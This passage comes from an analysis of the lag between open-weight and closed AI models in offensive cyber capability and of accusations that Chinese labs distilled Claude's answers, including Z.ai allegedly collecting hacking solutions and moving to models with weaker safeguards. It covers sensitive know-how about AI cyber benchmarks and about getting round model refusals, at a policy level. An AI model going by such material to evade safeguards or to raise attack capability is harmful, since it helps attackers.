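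*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The sequence of events makes it plausible, but no more than plausible, that the collected solutions helped. The previous model, GLM-5.2, already solved 43.3% of CyberGym's tasks in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and Z.ai had good reason to improve its successor's coding by other means. Only Z.ai could say how GLM-5.3 would have scored without the solutions.

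### What 151 million exchanges are worth

DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on 804,745 examples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 190 times as many, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's examples were finished training data, already filtered for correctness, while an exchange is a single request that may yield a long solution, a one-word grade or a refusal.

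Work with tools inflates the count further. When a coding agent opens a file, runs a test or edits a line, the software around it normally sends the model a new request each time, so one task can take dozens of exchanges. A rough conversion from exchanges $E$ to training examples $N$ is

$$N = \frac{E \times u \times p}{k}$$

where $u$ is the share of exchanges used to collect worked answers, $k$ is the number of exchanges per task and $p$ is the share of attempts good enough to keep. Suppose that Alibaba used every exchange for worked answers, that each task took 50, and that one attempt in four was worth keeping. Then 151 million exchanges would become 755,000 examples, slightly fewer than R1's students had. If each exchange were instead a separate question with a usable answer, there would be 151 million examples. Anthropic hasn't published $u$, $k$ or $p$, so the true number could be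 anywhere in between, or lower.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, estimated how many tokens the February counts represent. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, so Lambert considered this enough to improve a model meaningfully. The same assumption would give Alibaba 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the 4.3 billion in the set for R1's students. That seems like more fine-tuning data than anyone would need, so Alibaba's exchanges were probably shorter on average, or a large share of them never became training examples.

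The number of examples is also a poor guide to how much a student learns from them. Maths needs far fewer examples than programming, as R1's successors showed, and Lambert notes that training on an unsuitable teacher's answers can make the student worse. Anthropic says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use. It gives no figures, so its claim can't be used to estimate how much a student gains from a given number of exchanges.

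In the Z.ai case, the content of the exchanges matters more than their number. A few thousand correct solutions to hard security challenges could improve a model's hacking skill more than millions of grades for chat replies.

### Replies from China

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique. Tian is the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

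China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on 9 September, but it was responding to the American agencies' advisory, a day before Anthropic's report came out. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. This response defends distillation in general but doesn't address the false accounts or the forwarding of customers' requests, which Anthropic's case depends on.

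In August, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai said this before Anthropic published its report, so it was not responding to the charge that it had collected hacking solutions.

### Doubts about Anthropic's case

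Lambert's main criticism in February was that the volumes varied too much for a single explanation to cover them all. He thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He is surely right about the effect on a complete training run, as the arithmetic for grading shows, but this is less certain for a short run. R1's training used rewards for general helpfulness only in its last 400 steps, and at R1-Zero's batch size those steps would need about 205,000 grades. Small volume is also no longer a good defence for DeepSeek, given the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September.

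Lambert also argues that large-scale reinforcement learning has to use the student's own attempts, so a developer must still pay for most of the computation itself, however many of Claude's answers it has. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that grading by a closed model is unlikely to matter much, and that distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new domain and needs a first set of good answers. The Z.ai allegation fits that description well if Z.ai had few good hacking examples of its own. Distillation could therefore have a real effect on the cyber lag even if Lambert's general scepticism is justified.

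Some of the traffic may also have an innocent explanation. Developers routinely run competitors' models on benchmarks, and API records can't easily show whether a customer means to train on the answers. Latent Space's *Latent.Space x Interconnects x Ahead of AI Substack Live*, a discussion with Lambert and the researcher Sebastian Raschka, covers this topic. Benchmarks can also produce a lot of traffic. Five runs of a 500-task coding test at 50 requests per task come to 125,000 exchanges, not far below DeepSeek's count in February.

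Benchmarking can't plausibly explain 151 million exchanges, which would amount to more than 1,200 such rounds. It also doesn't explain why a company would make Claude write out its hidden reasoning or clean up old traces. Benchmarking is most plausible for Z.ai's hacking challenges, because a developer might well build a set of challenges and run American models on them to see how its own model compares. The switch to models with weaker safeguards is consistent with either purpose, since refusals would interfere with both comparing models and collecting solutions. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what the employees wrote about their purpose, if its records include that.

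Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, and has used the accusations to argue for tighter export controls on AI chips. It also planned to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. In Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, says the accusations might present Anthropic as strategically important or make investors doubt that it can protect its lead. He expected the doubts to have the larger effect. The Z.ai story flatters Anthropic more clearly, because in it Anthropic's safeguards on Fable drive the customer to a competitor, but Anthropic also admits that its own Opus 4.6 did the grading.

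Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) recalls that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries for training. Reddit separately complained about the collection of its users' posts. The comparison is fair as far as taking other people's text goes, and it weakens Anthropic's moral position. But it isn't evidence about whether Alibaba or Z.ai collected Claude's answers, or about what their models learned.

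It is harder to tell how much the companies needed Claude. Based on visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, Xu (2026) argues in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* that they distil because good training data is scarce. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and other professionals to write and check examples, and one team said the local vendors it had tried were a waste of money. Xu expected this to affect independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot much more than labs inside large technology groups, which have their own data. Eight days later, Reuters reported the accusation against Alibaba, one of those large groups, which now has by far the largest count. So either the shortage is wider than Xu thought, or companies distil even when they have alternatives.

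Xu also believes that China could build such a data industry fairly easily, and that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback. If so, Claude's answers mainly saved the companies time. That is still important for the cyber lag, because waiting a few more months for good security examples would be a large fraction of a lag of four to seven months.

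## GLM-5.2 and the UK measurement of the cyber lag

The estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's first public analysis of the cyber lag, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), breaking weak cryptography or exploiting a website. It sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, and its score was its average success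 rate.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed. Nobody defends the network, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

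On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks, so the similar result there is weak evidence by itself. V4-Pro was comparable to the older Claude Opus 4.5. On the network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trailed the best closed models at hacking even when it was released.

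Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months at 30.4 days per month. The other lags in the table are calculated the same way.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 6.7 months |
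| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | more than 7 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks. The lags are also less precise than their decimal places imply, because a slightly different score can match a model to a different release and change the lag by months. For example, GLM-5.2's two results differ by 2.4 months because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that long after Opus 4.5.

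AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence. AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so the quirks of any one range affect the result more. The steps also come in sequence, so a model that can't get past step 12 earns no credit for later steps it could have done. A stall is hard to interpret too, because the model may lack the hacking skill for that step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strongest on short, bounded tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap between open and closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. Long operations are also closer to what a real attacker does, so the lag is better measured for the less realistic kind of work.

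### What the runs cost

At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed.

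The lag does not reflect these prices, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. An attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget, which would buy about two and a half times as many solutions from GLM-5.2 as from Opus 4.6 on tasks that both can do. On tasks that a model solves only sometimes, the extra attempts would shorten the lag. Extra attempts help less on the network. One Opus run costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs, but the attacker gains little if nearly all 71 stall in the same place.

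### Has the lag shortened?

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The lag has probably shortened since then, but the evidence is limited because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. When it repeated the narrow tests with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

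The July result also provides little evidence about the closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict whether later open-weight models will make similar ones.

The lag in general ability seems to have grown slightly. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI had put the average at three months in October 2025. But AISI, using other organisations' data, had earlier given a range of four to eight months, so the size of the earlier lag is uncertain.

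### Other measurements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, agrees with AISI's narrow tasks that the model's hacking skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model succeeds with probability

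$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10 of solving it, or about a 9% chance.

CAISI also found that newer closed models scored well above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so their scores measure what they can do without the restrictions an ordinary customer would face.

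Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured difficulty by the time a human expert needs. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes an earlier use of this method, which takes human time as a stand-in for difficulty and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The usual form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lyptus had 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of about three hours, and open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Clark's *Import AI 452* identifies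 the open model as GLM-5, which Z.ai released on 11 February 2026.

By coincidence, Lyptus also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, a lag of $L$ months corresponds to a ratio of

$$\frac{h_{\text{closed}}}{h_{\text{open}}} = 2^{L/D}$$

With $L$ and $D$ both 5.7, the ratio is 2. On that trend, GLM-5 could handle tasks that take an expert roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as those the closed frontier could handle.

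### Why the measurements disagree

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 |
| UK simulated network | GLM-5.2 | 6.7 |
| US hacking scale | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 |
| US general scale | GLM-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Lyptus human task time | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| Epoch general index | best model at each date from January to May 2026 | 4, on average |
| Epoch hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7, in October |

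The two Epoch figures seem to show that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but overall matched only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI's general figure averages over the strongest open-weight model at each date, which was often not one of Z.ai's. In Epoch's data, GLM-5 scores 146.6 on the general index, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which came out almost ten months earlier. GLM-5's general lag was therefore much longer than the 5.7 months that Lyptus measured for its hacking. Z.ai's models seem relatively good at hacking, so a lag based on them may not apply to other developers' models.

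Epoch also counts its hacking lag from a different date than AISI does. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares the best open-weight model with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, counting back from October, when Epoch published the comparison, rather than from the release of GLM-5.3. A lag counted this way grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, whereas AISI's lag is fixed on the day of release.

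The number of tokens can matter more than any of this. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that 3.4-fold increase would normally take ten months. If closed models make better use of extra tokens than open ones, a test with a small budget will understate the lag. AISI's repeat with 50 million tokens suggests that this didn't distort its narrow results, but nobody has published the same check for GLM-5.

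The set-up can also change the horizon itself. Peters estimated that the best models of June 2025 had a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus found three hours. Progress may have been faster than the trend, but much of the difference is probably because Peters gave each model only one attempt at each task. Subtracting horizons from separate studies is therefore an unreliable way to estimate a lag.

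Developers can also prepare models for public tests, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but the model scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software benchmark. ExploitBench and CAISI's set of capture-the-flag challenges are both public, so the agreement between CAISI and AISI on hacking might partly reflect the model's familiarity with the tests.

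Giving each model a single ability score assumes that all models find roughly the same tasks hard. GLM-5.2 violates this assumption because it matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks but not on a long attack. CAISI's hacking scale contains no cyber range, so it supports AISI's figure of 4.3 months but is not evidence for or against the 6.7-month figure.

### The lag in December 2026

In the most recent published comparison, in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the hacking index. That is above GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

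The first closed models to reach GLM-5.3's level thus appeared in April, and Z.ai was presenting GLM-5.3 by August. AISI would measure the lag up to GLM-5.3's release, which gives about four months. By late October the lag had grown to the six or seven months that Epoch reports. If no open-weight model has passed GLM-5.3 since, it was between seven and eight months in early December. Moonshot's newest model probably hasn't changed this. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company deliberately reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. A developer can therefore choose to limit a model's hacking ability while still keeping up in general ability.

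These figures cover only the levels that open-weight models have already reached. No open-weight model had equalled Mythos Preview's 165 by late October, so the lag at that level was at least six months. The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171 by then, and the lag at that level can't be calculated until an open-weight model reaches that score.

AISI's ranges show the distance more concretely. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.2 reaches step 11 of The Last Ones on average, Kimi K3 reaches step 17, and the best American models average 28.5. The closed model GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to finishing that range in the July study, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which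 has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while its two Astra successors, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

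The closed models have improved more in some skills than in others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were almost equal in evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Open-weight models could therefore catch up in evasion while falling further behind in exploitation. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets, which limits what an open-weight model of the same ability could do.

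The same lag in months can also represent very different gaps in skill. AISI estimates that before Mythos Preview, the length of the hacking tasks closed models could complete doubled about every four to five months. At that pace, a lag of 4.3 months means closed models can complete tasks about twice as long as open models can, and a lag of 6.7 months means tasks two and a half to three times as long. If closed models are now improving faster, seven months represents a wider gap than it did in 2025. There are signs of faster improvement, at least in general ability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra.

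GLM-5.2's 4.3-month lag measures how far it trails frontier models, not whether learning from Claude's answers helped it get that close. The distillation accusations are hard to connect to this measurement because Anthropic's published count for Z.ai starts only in June, the month GLM-5.2 came out. Any distillation that helped GLM-5.2 must have happened mostly before then, and Anthropic has published no figures for that period.

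## Kimi K3 and how much of the catching up distillation explains

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month after GLM-5.2, allows a more direct test of why the lag has shrunk, because American officials named the model it had allegedly learned from, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and both models have public release dates. Moonshot instead attributes the gains mostly to the design of the network.

### What Moonshot built

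Moonshot made K3 available on its own services on 16 July 2026. It released the weights and a technical report on 27 July, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but each layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only 16 of them. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, each token uses 104 billion parameters, or under 4% of the total.

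Moonshot also changed how the model handles long inputs. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes more computation as the text grows. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it as tokens arrive. A summary loses detail, so Moonshot kept full attention in one layer out of every four. Only those layers have to store the whole history, which cuts the memory needed to store it by about three quarters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains a second change, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally.

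Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) credits these changes, "together with refined training and data recipes", with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2, the model of July 2025. What would that be worth? A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Bai (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so K2 took about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If K3 learned from the same number of tokens, it took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, or 3.25 times as many. Multiplied by the gain in efficiency, that equals about eight times K2's computation in one year, without any help from a teacher.

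But the factor of 2.5 covers data as well as architecture, and answers written by Claude would count as part of a "data recipe". Moonshot's number therefore can't settle the dispute, even if it is accurate.

*Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on the technical report, describes three stages after pre-training. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning to make nine specialist versions for different subjects and levels of effort. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists, which scored the new model's attempts. K3 is thus openly a product of distillation, but from Moonshot's own models. Fable 5 couldn't easily have served as a teacher in the last stage, since this kind of training normally needs the teacher's probabilities for each token. Claude's answers would fit most easily in the first stage, which needs only text.

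K3 came close to the best closed models in general ability. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its index, behind Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 trailed Fable 5 on most coding tests but beat it 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs.

### K3's hacking results

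K3 was much further behind at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the scores more exactly.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target (41 flaws) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
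| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs out of 10 | — | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 completed some of the earlier stages of the ExploitBench attacks but never the last, running code of the attacker's choice. With no successes in 41 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the leading American models succeeded almost half the time.

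The two institutes don't name the American models, but CAISI's earlier test of GLM-5.2 allows a rough comparison between K3 and Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model from April. In that test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. K3 led GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points, or about a fifth of that gap, though GLM-5.2's own score differed by three points between the two rounds. K3 was also below GPT-5.5, another April model, which had scored 40.7%. So in exploit development, the best open-weight model of July was still behind the best closed models of April.

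K3 came closer on the simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that Mythos Preview completed six runs out of ten, and an earlier version three. The site is a weak source, but its figure for Mythos Preview is in line with the best American results in the joint test. If the two models were equally good and had seven successes between them, Mythos Preview would get at least six of the seven only about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, though ten runs are too few to say how large it is.

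An attacker can try again, so a success rate of one in ten matters more than the average step suggests. If the true rate is 10%, seven runs give a better than even chance of at least one success. If 90% of input comes from a cheaper cache, as Moonshot claims, 100 million input tokens cost about $57 at its list prices, so seven runs of that size would cost around $400 before output charges. The true rate could also be well under 1%, which would make retrying expensive. Someone who downloads the weights avoids Moonshot's prices and monitoring, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, so most individuals couldn't run a private copy.

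Irregular also found both progress and limits. K3 was the first open-weight model in its tests to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models had begun to solve such challenges only in early 2026. K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where a model has to research flaws in real targets.

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, so a low score relative to Mythos Preview would be weak evidence about what Moonshot was able to build. K3.1 Pro is still one of the stronger open-weight models in general ability. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert placed it in the low 40s on the newest version of the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GLM-5.3 in the low 30s.

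### Did Fable 5's answers go into K3?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and called the practice "stealing proprietary US technology". The advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the charge in September. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot took data from Fable 5 to train K3 and from GPT-4o to train K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models among the alleged sources for K2 and K3.

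Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the exchange and quotes outside researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the timing, saying that Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the releases and had no actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026).

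The interval between Fable 5 and K3 was somewhat longer than Xian implied. Anthropic announced Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, whose release Epoch AI dates to 9 June, 37 days before K3. Xian's shorter interval is explained by Lawfare's October 2026 account of American model licensing, which says the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and they did not return until 1 July. Customers, and resellers acting for hidden customers, therefore had access to Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July before K3 appeared.

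Moonshot almost certainly had its base model before then. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern AI chip, pre-training at the size estimated above would take 10,000 chips about four weeks, leaving hardly any time for the later stages. Pre-training also did not need Fable, since it uses mostly ordinary text.

Fine-tuning is a different matter. R1's students learned from 4.3 billion tokens. One pass over that much text with a model of K3's size takes

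$$\frac{6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (4.3 \times 10^{9})}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{6} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

or about 1,900 chip-hours. A thousand chips could finish in two hours, and even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency they would need less than a day. Collecting the text needn't take long either. DeepSeek's alleged campaign in July averaged 864,000 exchanges a day, more than the whole number of examples that R1's students had, although many exchanges would not have made usable examples.

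So Xian's joke rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have added some of them near the end. A large late addition would have been awkward because fine-tuning came first, and adding examples to it would have meant repeating the specialists' reinforcement learning and the merger. Moonshot also says that late in the project an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on low-level chip code, so a capable version existed some time before launch. Moonshot could more easily have used Fable to grade answers, write tasks for reinforcement learning or supply a short last round of examples.

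Older Claude models are a more likely source than Fable. Anthropic attributed at least 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and another 23 million between May and July. If those 23 million were spread evenly, about 19 million came before K3's launch, and Moonshot could have used Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.8 for many of them. The timing defence doesn't answer this broader charge. OpenAI's published counts cover activity from 24 to 28 July, too late to have contributed to the K3 that Moonshot launched on 16 July.

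The GPT-4o claim also has a timing problem. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign from "at least mid-2025", and K2 first came out that July, so the entry makes more sense for later versions of K2. OpenAI released GPT-4o itself in 2024, early enough for any version.

The forensic research on leaked reasoning traces from August 2026, which The Stack covered, also implicated Kimi models without proving anything.

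### The case for distillation as the main cause

A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the official's argument without any figures to support it. A good case for this claim would begin with what Chinese developers lack. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies have roughly ten times the computing power of the rest. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Xu found that they also had trouble buying good training data at home. Companies with these disadvantages should be falling further behind, but AISI's figures suggest that they caught up in hacking.

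Distillation is a cheap substitute for both of the missing things. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that its attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. An American model answers a hard question once, and the Chinese team can use the answer in every later training run. R1's 32B student showed how large the benefit can be. Some gains that look like the result of a developer's own reinforcement learning may also have begun with answers from another developer's model.

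Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and improve material in languages other than Chinese. These documents are better evidence than accusations because the developers describe the practice themselves. But most of the examples concern smaller or specialised models, which a teacher model helps most, and they don't show what went into a flagship such as K3.

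K3's uneven scores may also be evidence of distillation. The Decoder argues that Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking questions, so a model trained mostly on Claude's public answers would learn programming and office work but little exploitation. K3 fits this description, since its general scores are close to Fable's but it produced no complete exploits.

A simpler explanation is that Moonshot may not have trained K3 much on exploits. K3 was also still better at exploits than GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, faces similar accusations. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's hacking was ahead of its general ability. If filtered Claude answers caused K3's hacking to lag its general ability, something else must have produced the opposite pattern at Z.ai. If The Decoder is right about K3, distillation helped Moonshot catch up in general ability but did much less to shorten its cyber lag, which makes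 it harder to call distillation the main cause of a shorter lag in hacking.

### The case for distillation as one factor among several

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They have an interest in saying so, but K3 provides some checkable evidence for their claim. Its architecture is in the published weights and code, and Moonshot could not have obtained it by querying Claude. Moonshot was also responsible for the model's size. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises the report's argument that open developers had put much of their recent effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while staying at around one trillion parameters. K3 has nearly three times as many.

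Access to American models did not produce a comparable leap earlier, so access alone does not explain this one. The agencies say that Moonshot was already collecting answers in mid-2025. That November it released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, both in hacking and in other areas. Perhaps Moonshot collected far more answers in 2026, or learned to use them better.

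Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can explain another part of the progress. Bai describes a large system for generating agent tasks for K2, followed by a joint reinforcement learning stage, and K3's nine specialists extend this approach. Such training can take a model past its teacher, so it could account for K3's lead over Fable on SWE Marathon. The test set-up could also explain part of the lead, because the two models may have behaved differently in it for reasons other than skill.

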